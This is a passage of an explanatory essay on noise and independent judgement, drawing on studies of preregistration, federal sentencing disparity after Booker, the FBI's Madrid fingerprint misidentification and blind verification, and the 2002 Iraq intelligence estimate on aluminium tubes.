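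The authors' mistake is easier to understand because researchers can test for both decline and replication by checking whether later results are about as large as the first ones. If they are, the effect has not declined and the finding has replicated. But the success rate can depend heavily on how researchers define replication, as it did in SCORE. A reader who believed the authors had fixed their definition in advance would therefore trust the 86% more than one who knew they might have chosen it later.

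The retraction shows that a claim of preregistration needs checking like any other. The paper passed peer review with the incorrect statement in it, and critics could challenge the statement because the project's records were public. The retraction doesn't show that large samples or preregistration fail to improve replicability, since the 16 findings and their replications still exist.

### Does registration hinder exploration?

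Some researchers fear that registration will discourage unexpected discoveries like penicillin. A biologist who notices something odd in the data should follow it up, and a plan written a year earlier may turn out to be wrong.

Registration allows researchers to change their plans and explore their data, provided they say so. CONSORT accepts declared changes, and Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it began, identifying both as additions in the article. Researchers can also publish exploratory analyses in a Registered Report, but they can't present an idea suggested by the data as if the same data had tested it. In their work on precognition, Walleczek and colleagues treated an unexpected shortage of correct guesses as a prediction to test rather than a discovery.

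Setting aside half the data to confirm discoveries reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to find, a drawback that is easy to overlook when data are plentiful. Suppose a researcher looks for connections between a disease and 20 unrelated factors. The chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If the researcher explores only half the data and tests any apparent connections on the other half, the chance that a false one survives both steps is about 5%. But a real connection that the full data would reveal 80% of the time has only about a 51% chance of showing up in each half, and 26% in both.

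Someone studying a rare disease, or an earthquake that will not happen again, may reasonably use all the data for exploration, publish any connection they find as exploratory, and leave the test to whoever next has suitable data. This works only if journals accept papers that openly describe their findings as untested. If journals prefer papers that present every finding as predicted, researchers will still have a reason to hide their exploration.

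## Sentencing guidelines in the United States federal courts

Sentencing guidelines limit the choices a judge can make after seeing a defendant's case, so that the punishment depends less on which judge imposes it. Registration similarly limits what researchers can choose after they see their data.

In 1974 the judges of the Second Circuit, a group of federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran what amounted to a noise audit of their own sentencing. Fifty judges received files on the same defendants and returned the sentences they would have imposed (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*). Twenty of the files came from real cases typical of the courts' work. For a union official convicted of extortionate lending and tax offences, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years and no fine. At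 least a dozen judges chose 15 years or more, and at least a dozen chose eight years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

Removing a few notoriously harsh or lenient judges would not have reduced the disagreement much. Of the 29 judges whose average severity was close to the middle, 26 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. Most of the disagreement was therefore pattern noise rather than level noise. Experienced judges also disagreed widely. So did judges from a district where they normally discussed each sentence with two colleagues, although they worked alone in the experiment.

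The judges knew that nobody would go to prison, so they may have taken less care. They also had to guess at the effect of parole, which released many prisoners early. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, cite a later reanalysis in which much of the apparent difference came from judges' different assumptions about how long a defendant would serve. That weakens the comparison of prison terms, but it can't explain why some judges chose prison and others probation.

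### From Frankel's complaint to a table of 258 boxes

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, helped organise the experiment. In a 1973 book he had called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to follow the rule of law. A judge could usually choose any sentence up to a high legal maximum, and appeal courts almost never reviewed the choice. Frankel proposed a permanent commission to write guidelines. The encyclopedia article *Sentencing* reports that 15 states and the federal government had adopted this idea in some form by 1999.

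Liberals disliked the unequal treatment of similar offenders, and conservatives also thought many sentences were too lenient. Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican, sponsored the Sentencing Reform Act, which became law in 1984. It abolished parole for future federal offenders and created the United States Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines. The guidelines applied to crimes committed from November 1987 onward.

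The guidelines assign each case an offence level, from 1 to 43, for the seriousness of the crime, and a criminal history category, from I to VI, for the defendant's record. These two numbers correspond to one of 258 boxes in a table, each containing a range of months in prison.

Suppose a man hands a bank teller a note demanding money, shows no weapon and leaves with $5,000. Under the guidelines manual of November 2025, robbery starts at level 20, and taking a bank's money adds two levels. He promptly pleads guilty, which can take off three, so he ends at level 19. He recently served a two-year prison sentence for another crime, which puts him in category II. His range is 33 to 41 months:

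| Offence level | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30–37 | 33–41 | 37–46 | 63–78 |
| 22 | 41–51 | 46–57 | 51–63 | 84–105 |
| 24 | 51–63 | 57–71 | 63–78 | 100–125 |

If he had gone to trial and lost, he would probably have stayed at level 22, with a range of 46 to 57 months. If he had pleaded guilty but brandished a gun during the robbery, five more levels would have put him at level 24, with a range of 57 to 71 months.

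The top of a range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. Two judges who agree on the facts and stay within the range can therefore give the man with the note sentences that differ by at most eight months. In the 1974 experiment, the sentences for one bank robber ran from five to 18 years.

Even when the guidelines were binding, judges could sometimes sentence outside the range. They could go below it if the defendant had helped prosecute someone else and the prosecutor asked for a reduction. They could go above or below it if the case had unusual features that the guidelines did not adequately cover. In the mid-1990s, judges used the first exception in nearly 20% of cases and the second in another 10% to 12%.

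### Why random assignment reveals differences between judges

It is hard to tell from ordinary court records whether guidelines make judges more consistent. A judge who gives longer sentences than another may have seen worse crimes. Researchers can try to compare similar cases, but they must first decide which cases are similar. In a 1991 study, the Sentencing Commission classified cases by the factors in its own guidelines and found less disparity once the guidelines applied. Anderson and colleagues point out that this mostly showed that judges were following the guidelines.

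The researchers avoided the problem by using the fact that many courts assign cases to judges at random. Some clerks drew judges' names from a shuffled deck of cards, and others pulled envelopes out of a spinning drum. Over many cases, each judge in a courthouse should therefore receive about the same mix of crimes and defendants. If one judge's sentences average 36 months and another's 30, any difference beyond chance comes from the judges, so the researchers don't need to know which cases were alike.

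Chance alone can produce large differences between judges' average sentences, though. A typical judge in the study had only about 80 cases in two years, so a few very long sentences could move the average a lot. In a simulation of 1986–87 in which all the judges in a courthouse were equally severe, the average gap between two of them was still about 24%. Anderson and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate how much of the observed spread was not due to chance. They also left out courts where the mix of offences suggested that cases had not been assigned randomly.

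Their final sample had 77,201 cases from 26 court offices. They estimated that the expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. The gap in months fell proportionally less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

The guidelines may not explain all of the fall in disparity. In 1986 Congress had also introduced severe minimum sentences for drug crimes, which judges could seldom go below. The largest fall came in 1988 and 1989, even though about half of the cases filed in those years concerned crimes committed too early for the guidelines or met legal challenges to them. Before the guidelines, parole officials may also have evened out some of the differences in the time prisoners actually served.

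The method also misses most of what the 1974 experiment found. Suppose one judge gives robbers 60 months and fraudsters 20, while another does the reverse. If they hear equal numbers of each, both average 40 months and the measured gap is zero, although every defendant's sentence depends heavily on the judge. The guidelines probably reduced this pattern noise too, since they put all robbers with the same score in the same narrow range, but comparing averages can't show by how much.

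### What happened after *Booker*

A jury convicted Freddie Booker of a drug offence after hearing that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine. On those facts, the guidelines allowed a sentence of up to 262 months, or nearly 22 years. The judge then decided that Booker had probably dealt in another 566 grams, which raised the range, and sentenced him to 30 years. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines of this kind violated the right to a jury trial, and it made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range, but they may choose a sentence outside it. Two decisions in December 2007 gave judges more freedom. *Gall* required appeal courts to defer more to sentences outside the range, and *Kimbrough* let judges reject a guideline because they disagreed with its policy.

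Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked sentencing records to individual judges and kept 270,334 cases from courthouses that passed tests of random assignment. Before *Booker*, defendants who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received an extra 2.6 months. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, they received an extra 5.3 months. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two randomly chosen judges rose from about 2.9 months to 6.0. (These figures should not be set directly beside those from the 1990s, because the samples and methods differ.)

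An earlier study of ten judges in Boston found an even larger change. Before *Booker*, some of these judges sentenced below the guideline range in about 16% of cases. Afterwards, one judge's rate reached 53%, while other judges' rates hardly changed. Yang found that differences between judges grew more in Boston than in the average courthouse, so Boston was not representative of the country.

The Sentencing Commission later compared judges working in the same city. For *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), it analysed 143,589 cases and 413 judges in 30 cities. It worked out how far each judge's sentences were, on average, above or below the bottom of the guideline range, and compared that figure with the city's average. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2019 summary gives these results:

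| Period | Average spread between judges in a city | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to December 2007 | 18.2 | 5.8 |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| October 2011 to September 2017 | 27.6 | 8.3 |

The spread is the difference in percentage points between the harshest and most lenient judges. For a defendant whose range starts at 60 months, a spread of 18.2 points equals about 11 months and one of 27.6 points about 17 months. Differences between judges grew over the whole period in 25 of the 30 cities, though more slowly after 2011.

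The Commission's figures start after *Booker*, so they can't show how much difference the decision itself made. They also cover only about half of the cases in those cities. The Commission left out cases in which a legal minimum overrode the guidelines or the judge reduced a sentence because the defendant had helped prosecutors. The judges also changed between periods. Yang's 2014 article of the same name found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the binding system, so some of the later growth may have come from retirements and new appointments.

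Most judges nonetheless preferred their new freedom. In a 2010 survey by the Commission, 75% said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% chose the mandatory one. Judges may like having more power, but they also see cases that fit the table badly. In 1987 Stephen Trott, then a senior Justice Department official, urged the Commission to leave judges little discretion. He later became a judge, and by 1994 he had changed his mind about the table, concluding that "the cure is worse than the disease".

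### A rule can make a bias uniform

In 1986 Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for dealing in 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, from which crack is made. The Commission built this 100-to-1 ratio into the guidelines. The Supreme Court noted in *Kimbrough* that about 85% of federal crack defendants were Black, so the rule fell mainly on them.

Derrick Kimbrough's guideline range for drug and gun offences was 228 to 270 months. The trial judge calculated that it would have been 97 to 106 months if all the cocaine had been powder rather than crack, and sentenced him to 180 months, the legal minimum. If every judge had followed the guidelines exactly, a noise audit would have found almost perfect agreement about defendants like Kimbrough. Anderson and colleagues deliberately count only differences between decision-makers, so their measure would not have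 detected a problem either. They leave open whether the law is right to punish crack more severely.

Defenders of guidelines can reply that a written bias is easier to find and correct than one spread across the habits of hundreds of judges. Critics could point to a single number, and Congress reduced the ratio to about 18 to 1 in 2010, but the correction took 24 years. Congress had blocked the Commission's 1995 proposal to treat the two drugs equally. Until *Booker* and *Kimbrough*, a judge who thought the ratio unjust could do little about it.

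The same trade-off between noise and bias makes *Booker* harder to evaluate. Law360 quotes a response to the Commission's 2019 findings attributing the disparity mostly to judges "aspiring to be more lenient" than overly severe guidelines. If the guidelines were too severe, judges who departed from them added noise but reduced bias.

The error equation allows a rough comparison of bias and noise. Yang's estimates imply that the variance between judges' averages rose from 2.6² to 5.3², an increase of about 21. Suppose the guidelines were 12 months too harsh on average, and judges' new freedom cut that to 11. Squared bias would fall by 23, from 144 to 121, slightly more than offsetting the extra noise. If the guidelines had been about right, the same one-month reduction in sentences would have made matters worse. The calculation leaves out any growth in pattern noise, and people who disagree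 about the right severity will also disagree about the bias. Still, it shows that a doubling of the differences between judges does not prove that sentencing got worse.

Researchers and campaigners also disagree about whether *Booker* widened racial gaps. Yang (2015) estimated in *Free at Last?* that Black defendants received two months more in prison than white defendants after the decision. In *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), a campaign document critical of mandatory sentencing, Justice Roundtable maintains that the gap has shrunk significantly.

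Part of the disagreement may depend on which defendants are compared. Suppose the guidelines require 60 months for crack dealers, all of them Black, and 20 months for powder dealers, all of them white. The average racial gap is 40 months, but a researcher who compares only defendants with the same guideline range will find no gap. If judges then use their discretion to cut the crack sentences to 50 months, the average gap falls to 30. A comparison within ranges is good at detecting unequal treatment by judges, but it cannot show whether the ranges themselves are fair.

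### Prosecutors gain what judges lose

A binding table makes the charges and facts that go into it more important, and judges don't choose the charges. A prosecutor might charge a drug dealer with an offence that carries a five-year minimum, or with using a telephone to arrange the deal, which normally carries a four-year maximum. Anderson and colleagues cite a former chief prosecutor who described the telephone charge as a popular way to avoid minimum sentences. Police also influence the result, since an undercover agent can raise the offence level by asking a dealer for a larger amount.

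Prosecutors also decide whether to request a reduction for a defendant who has helped them. In 1994 judges granted this reduction in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Defendants in Pennsylvania may have had more information to offer, but different policies in the prosecutors' offices more likely explain so large a gap. Before the guidelines, a judge could make up for an unusually harsh charge by imposing a shorter sentence, and parole officials could release the prisoner early. The new system abolished parole and left judges much less room to compensate.

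Prosecutors' charging decisions are harder to study than sentences. A judge announces a sentence in open court and gives reasons that an appeal court can review, but a prosecutor seldom has to explain why one defendant faced a lesser charge. Comparing judges who receive cases at random does not reveal inconsistent charging, because each judge receives a similar mix of lenient and severe charging decisions. The measured gap between judges could fall to zero while the same judge gave two equally guilty defendants very different sentences because they had been charged differently.

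Giving judges more discretion does not necessarily reduce prosecutors' discretion. Yang's 2014 article found that prosecutors appeared to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on which judge had the case. They can do this by bringing new charges after the court has assigned a judge. Random assignment makes judges' cases similar only at the start, so some of the disparity that seems to come from judges may come from prosecutors reacting to them. The 2015 study found that prosecutors also responded to *Booker* by charging Black defendants with offences that carried binding minimum sentences. Making the guidelines mandatory again would not remove either source of disparity.

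One reply is that prosecutors had wide charging powers long before 1987, and that reducing one of two sources of noise improves the system. The second claim is true only if the other source does not grow or matter more as a result. To find out, researchers would need to follow cases from arrest to release and compare outcomes for similar suspects handled by different prosecutors.

### Treating unlike cases alike

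Two people can fall in the same box of the sentencing table and still deserve different sentences. One bank robber may have planned the crime and chosen the target, while another may be an addict whom a relative pressured into it. A rule that gives both the same sentence is consistent, but it may be wrong in both cases.

Suppose the right sentences for the two are 40 and 20 months. A rule that gives both 30 months is wrong by 10 months each time, a mean squared error of 100. If judges' sentences are right on average for each but vary with a standard deviation of 8 months, their mean squared error is 64. With a standard deviation of 12 months, it is 144. Discretion is therefore better only if the judges' noise causes less error than the rule does by ignoring the differences between cases.

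The 1974 experiment suggests that judges might not agree on which differences matter. Researchers asked 43 judges whether they would change their sentence for a heroin seller if he were addicted. Fifteen would not, five would reduce it and one would increase it. Twelve would first send him for observation, and the rest wanted other information or gave no usable answer. If judges can't agree on whether addiction is a reason for leniency, letting them consider it will produce different sentences for the same offender.

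The Commission can instead write more distinctions into the rules. That keeps sentences consistent, but judges complained in the 1990s that the guidelines were too complicated for victims and defendants to understand. Every added distinction also gives lawyers another fact to dispute or bargain over.

### Changes in 2024 and 2025

The Commission can send amendments to Congress each year by 1 May, and they normally take effect on 1 November unless Congress blocks them. An amendment that took effect in 2024 addressed a problem related to Booker's case. Judges calculating a range had been able to count conduct even if a jury had acquitted the defendant of it, as long as they thought the defendant had more likely than not done it. They now generally may not count conduct for which the defendant was acquitted in federal court.

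In 2025 the Commission simplified the procedure. Judges were previously supposed to calculate the range, consider the manual's list of reasons for departing from it, and then weigh the general purposes of sentencing set out in law. Since *Booker*, they had increasingly skipped the list and relied on the general purposes. The Commission removed most of the list but kept the reduction for defendants who help prosecutors. It did not intend the change to alter sentences. Judges remain as free as before to leave the range, so there is little reason to expect the change to narrow the differences between their sentences.

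Another 2025 amendment addressed a case where the guidelines treated different offenders alike. Because drug sentences depend heavily on weight, a courier paid a small fee to carry a package could start at the same offence level as the person who organised the shipment. The amendment made it easier for couriers, lookouts and others in minor roles to receive a lower level. A judge still has to decide whose role was minor, so distinguishing couriers from organisers brings back a little discretion.

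## The Madrid fingerprint error and blind verification

Forensic examiners often connect a person with a crime by comparing a latent print, the mark a finger accidentally leaves on an object, with a known print taken in ink or by a scanner. Latent prints are often smudged or incomplete, and there is no formula for how much similarity is enough to declare a match. Professional guidelines in the United States therefore require a second examiner to verify every match, but in 2004 this check failed at the FBI.

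On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and asked other countries to help identify the fingerprints on it. On 19 March the FBI Laboratory matched one of them to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents watched him around the clock, secretly searched his home and office, and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness. Mayfield said the print was not his. On 19 May a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI, but that same day Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its match on 24 May.

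*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, traces the error and draws on interviews with about 70 people.

### From a lookalike to a match

Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked the main features of the latent print so that a computer could search for it in databases covering more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. Mayfield, whose prints were on file because of a dismissed burglary charge from his teens, ranked fourth. None of the candidates had left the print, because Daoud was not in the database.

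Searching a large database makes a misleading resemblance much more likely. If one finger in 500 million looked as much like a given latent print as Mayfield's did, police who compared the print with one suspect's ten fingers would find such a lookalike once in 50 million cases. A search of 47 million people's fingers would find at least one about 61% of the time.

Examiners mainly compare the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Ten points in the latent print fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, which is extremely unusual. Once the examiners had seen that resemblance, they went back to the blurred parts of the latent print and thought they saw further features that Mayfield's print had suggested to them. They ended up with at least 15 points, more than the 12 that Spain and several other countries used as a threshold, but the additional points were not fully independent evidence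 for the match. The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which corresponded to Daoud's finger.

Under FBI rules, a single difference between two prints excludes a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. This rule should have prevented the error. The whole upper left part of the latent print did not match Mayfield's print, and Green decided that it came from a separate touch, although the ridges continued across the gap. The examiners explained away several other differences. Each explanation was plausible, but each left some doubt, so it was less likely that all of them were right.

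### What the other examiners added

John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, formally verified the match, knowing that Green had already made it. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, also agreed, though he had not yet done a complete examination himself and the upper left part of the print had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Another unit chief then did what the laboratory called a peer review, which checked the format of Green's report but not the match.

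Two more examiners, neither of them the official verifier, looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences, but neither pressed the point. One found the comparison too difficult to complete in the time available. The other did not believe there had been a separate touch, but returned the prints because of a lack of time and may have mentioned some concerns to Green in passing.

Some invented numbers show how little agreement is worth when later examiners follow the first. Let an examiner declare a match for 80% of pairs that come from the same finger and for 10% of close lookalikes. Because the candidate came from a computer's list, let the odds that he is the right man start at 1 to 50. Four examiners then all declare a match:

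| How the three later examiners decide | All four agree when it is the same finger | All four agree when it is a lookalike | Chance that the match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges afresh | 41% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Each follows the first half the time | 58% | 1.7% | 41% |
| Each always follows the first | 80% | 10% | 14% |

In the last row, the first examiner raises the odds from 1:50 to 8:50, and the other three leave them unchanged, like the second check that copied the first in the earlier filter example. A judge who heard only that four experts agreed could not tell which row applied.

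The Inspector General did not find compelling evidence that Massey's knowledge of the first conclusion had caused the error. Massey declined to be interviewed and had not been required to write down his reasoning. The court's expert, Kenneth Moses, made the same mistake without any pressure to support an FBI colleague, which suggests that the error did not depend on loyalty. But the court had appointed Moses to review the FBI's match, so he also knew the FBI's conclusion beforehand. His agreement doesn't show what he would have concluded from two unlabelled prints. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened in June 2004 thought that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the verification.

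The FBI had an earlier chance to catch the error. On 13 April it learned that the Spanish police laboratory's comparison of the prints had been negative. Two days later the FBI said it was "absolutely confident" in the match, without first asking the Spanish examiners for their reasons or giving the prints to someone who had not yet taken a position.

### Contextual bias

By then the FBI's examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They had known neither fact when they made the match, so his religion did not cause the original error. But one of them admitted that the laboratory might have reconsidered the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements. Contextual bias occurs when irrelevant information, such as a suspect's religion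 or confession, influences an examiner's judgement of whether two prints match.

Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested whether contextual information could change examiners' conclusions in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006). They chose five experienced examiners who had each declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague showed each examiner the prints from that earlier case, described them as the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked the examiner to ignore this and judge the prints. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original conclusion.

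With only five examiners, the true share who would change their minds could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation, though. If examiners abandoned one match in five on a second look, at least four out of five would do so less than 1% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that context can sway examiners, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in normal work, where few cases come with so strong a hint. The hint also pointed away from a match, whereas the information about Mayfield made the FBI less willing to abandon one.

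### How often examiners are wrong

After the Madrid error, an FBI committee recommended testing examiners on prints whose source was known. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), two of whom worked for the FBI, report the first large test in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The pairs from different people were difficult ones found by searching the FBI's database.

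Examiners wrongly matched different people's prints in six of 4,083 comparisons, a false positive rate of 0.1%. False negatives were far more common. When both prints came from the same finger and examiners considered the latent print good enough to support a match, they wrongly concluded that the prints came from different fingers 7.5% of the time. Of the 169 examiners, 85% made at least one false negative error.

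An average of 23 examiners judged each pair. No two made the same false positive, and on five of the six pairs where one occurred, a large majority correctly ruled out a match. A second examiner working blind would therefore probably have contradicted all six errors.

Wrong exclusions were more likely to recur. One examiner's rate of wrong exclusions was 5.3%, with latent prints judged unusable included in the total. If examiners' errors were independent, two would both wrongly exclude the same pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimate 0.85% on the same basis, because some prints are distorted in ways that mislead many people. A second examiner would therefore repeat about 16% of the wrong exclusions (0.85 / 5.3) and disagree with the other 84%. Disagreement gives the laboratory a reason to look again, though it doesn't show which examiner is right.

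The newest comparable study is *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons* (2025), by Hicklin and colleagues, who tested examiners in 2022 on prints from the FBI's newer search system. It finds closer lookalikes than the old one, which could have made false positives more common. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, explain that each examiner received 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different people, without knowing the proportions. Here are the results of the two studies with unusable prints included in both:

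| | 2011 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 169 | 156 |
| False positives | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| False negatives | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| False positives that another examiner repeated | none | none |
| False negatives that another examiner would repeat | about 16% | 15% |

Error rates have changed little. One examiner made most of the false positives in the newer study, so the apparent doubling reflects that person's performance more than the profession's. False negatives fell by about a fifth, but the two studies used different prints and examiners.

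These averages don't show that blind verification would have caught the Madrid error, because they cover many pairs that are easier to tell apart. A mandatory proficiency test taken by 125 fingerprint agencies included two pairs of very close lookalikes. On one pair, 17 of 107 answers were false matches (15.9%), and on the other, 27 of 96 were (28.1%). If a blind verifier had the same 28% chance of being fooled as the first examiner, more than a quarter of the false matches on such a pair would pass verification. Examiners who work separately can still share errors because they are looking at the same deceptive print. AI reviewers of the same paper also seem to share errors.

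The share of declared matches that are wrong can be much higher than the false positive rate of 0.2%. Suppose a computer returns 20 candidates for each of 1,000 latent prints, and the right person is always among them. At the rates in the 2025 study, an examiner who compared them all would declare 626 correct matches and 38 false ones (0.2% of 19,000), so about 6% of the declared matches would be wrong. Most real candidates are probably easier to exclude than the study's pairs, which would lower that figure, but every declared match is false when the right person is missing from the list, as Daoud was.

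The participants also knew they were being tested, which may have made them more or less careful. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) accepts that examiners can be very accurate but points out that laboratories follow no standard method. The measured error rates therefore come from an unknown mix of working practices, and nobody can say which practices a laboratory should copy to achieve the same accuracy.

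### Documenting first and verifying blind

The simplest reform to prevent backward reasoning is to have the examiner study the latent print alone and record its features before seeing any suspect's print. If the examiner first marks a point as unclear and later calls it a ridge ending because the suspect has one there, the notes would show the change. By 2011 the FBI had begun to document the analysis of the latent print separately from the comparison, according to the Inspector General's follow-up report, quoted in Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI’s Progress Responding to the Recommendations*. It had also introduced blind verification in certain cases, including those with a single identification, like Mayfield's. The FBI reviewed earlier cases in which a database search had led to a match on a single print, and found no other false positives.

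In blind verification, the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. Wortman (2018), in *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications*, describes how the United States Army's criminal investigation laboratory applied it to every comparison for six months. The verifier received only the latent print and the known prints, without the first examiner's notes or any indication of whether the known prints came from a victim or a database search. The verifier could still ask about things that affect a print's appearance, such as the surface it was on. Afterwards the two examiners compared conclusions and resolved any conflict under a set procedure.

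If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, every verifier will know what the first examiner decided, even if the conclusion is hidden. Ulery and colleagues therefore recommend also sending exclusions and other results, which makes the procedure more expensive.

There seems to be no national count of the laboratories that use blind verification. A related practice is blind proficiency testing, in which examiners do not know that a case is a test. In the last available survey, which the government conducted in 2014 and which covered the country's 409 public forensic laboratories, 97% used some kind of proficiency test but only 10% used blind ones (cited in Neuman, Hong and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing verification and blind proficiency testing at forensic laboratories*).

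In *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), the US forensic standards body OSAC recommends blind verification in several circumstances but gives reasons not to require it. OSAC calls the practice costly, says it is unclear whether it produces more accurate results than open verification, and knows of no complete published study that compares the costs and benefits of the two.

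The objection is partly right. The accuracy studies show how many errors a fresh examiner would catch, but not how many a verifier who knew the first conclusion would miss. Researchers could measure that by giving examiners the same false matches and telling a randomly chosen half of the examiners the first conclusion. Until then, the case for blind verification rests on Dror's small experiment, the Madrid case, and the general point that a copied judgment adds no evidence. That seems enough to justify blind verification when a case depends on one print from a database search, where an error is both more likely and more harmful.

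It is less clear that laboratories should verify everything blind. In the 2011 study, about 0.2% of declared matches and 11% of exclusions were wrong. With the same mix of cases, a laboratory that blindly rechecked 1,000 matches would find about two errors. If each check took two hours, that would be 1,000 hours per error found. Rechecking 1,000 exclusions would find about 90 errors. Most laboratories do not verify exclusions routinely, partly because there are so many. A wrong exclusion rarely puts an innocent person in jail, but it can let a guilty one go free, so a laboratory has to weigh many wrong exclusions against a few wrong matches. Blind checks of matches would also add less work than this calculation implies, because laboratories already pay a second examiner to verify matches.

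American courts have begun to re-examine the reliability of fingerprint evidence. In *State v. French G. Lee* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a trial court should have held a hearing on the question. Morgan Lewis' *NJ Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence* (2026) reports that the ruling was unanimous, and that the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had asked for strict limits on how experts present such evidence to juries. An order of the New Jersey Supreme Court (2026) recalled a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to conduct the hearing, for a term running from 1 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 unless the court changes it.

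## Intelligence analysis after the Iraq weapons estimate

In 2002 four American intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. They were wrong, and their judgments were less independent than they appeared, as with the examiners who matched the Madrid fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. Two other agencies objected in writing, but this had little effect.

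*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of judgment that U.S. intelligence agencies issue together. In it, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002, and the United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found no stockpiles of biological weapons and no substantial stockpiles of chemical ones.

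Two official inquiries examined what went wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, covered Iraq in its *Case Study*.

### Two dissents and a majority

A centrifuge for enriching uranium needs a tube that can spin extremely fast without breaking, and some rockets use similar tubes as casings. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, and the agencies that handled intercepted communications and satellite images agreed. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were probably for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) agreed with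 Energy.

The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy had published the dimensions in August 2001. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons advised that rockets were a "highly unlikely" use, which made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. The two main Army rocket analysts later told the WMD Commission that they had not known the size of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer had suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

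The estimate recorded both dissents in its key judgments, the summary at the front. Energy's objection was one sentence in brackets, and INR's alternative view was two paragraphs at the end of the summary.

Energy's dissent about the tubes carried less weight because Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Energy based that conclusion on other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports that it had sought uranium in Africa. The CIA and DIA thought this evidence was not enough without the tubes. If Energy was right about the tubes and the CIA was right about the other evidence, there was no good case that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, which was INR's position. The estimate counted the agencies that supported the conclusion, which obscured their disagreement about the reasons for it. An Energy analyst later told the commission that the department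 "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding.

Counting the agencies on each side also gave Energy's nuclear specialists no more weight than anyone else. Suppose that Energy is right about centrifuges 90% of the time and each of the four agencies on the other side is right 60% of the time. If all five judge independently and the odds start even, there is a 64% chance that Energy is right, although it is outnumbered four to one. If two of the four follow the other two, the CIA and DIA, the chance rises to 80%. INR's support would add little, because INR said it was accepting the technical judgment of Energy's experts.

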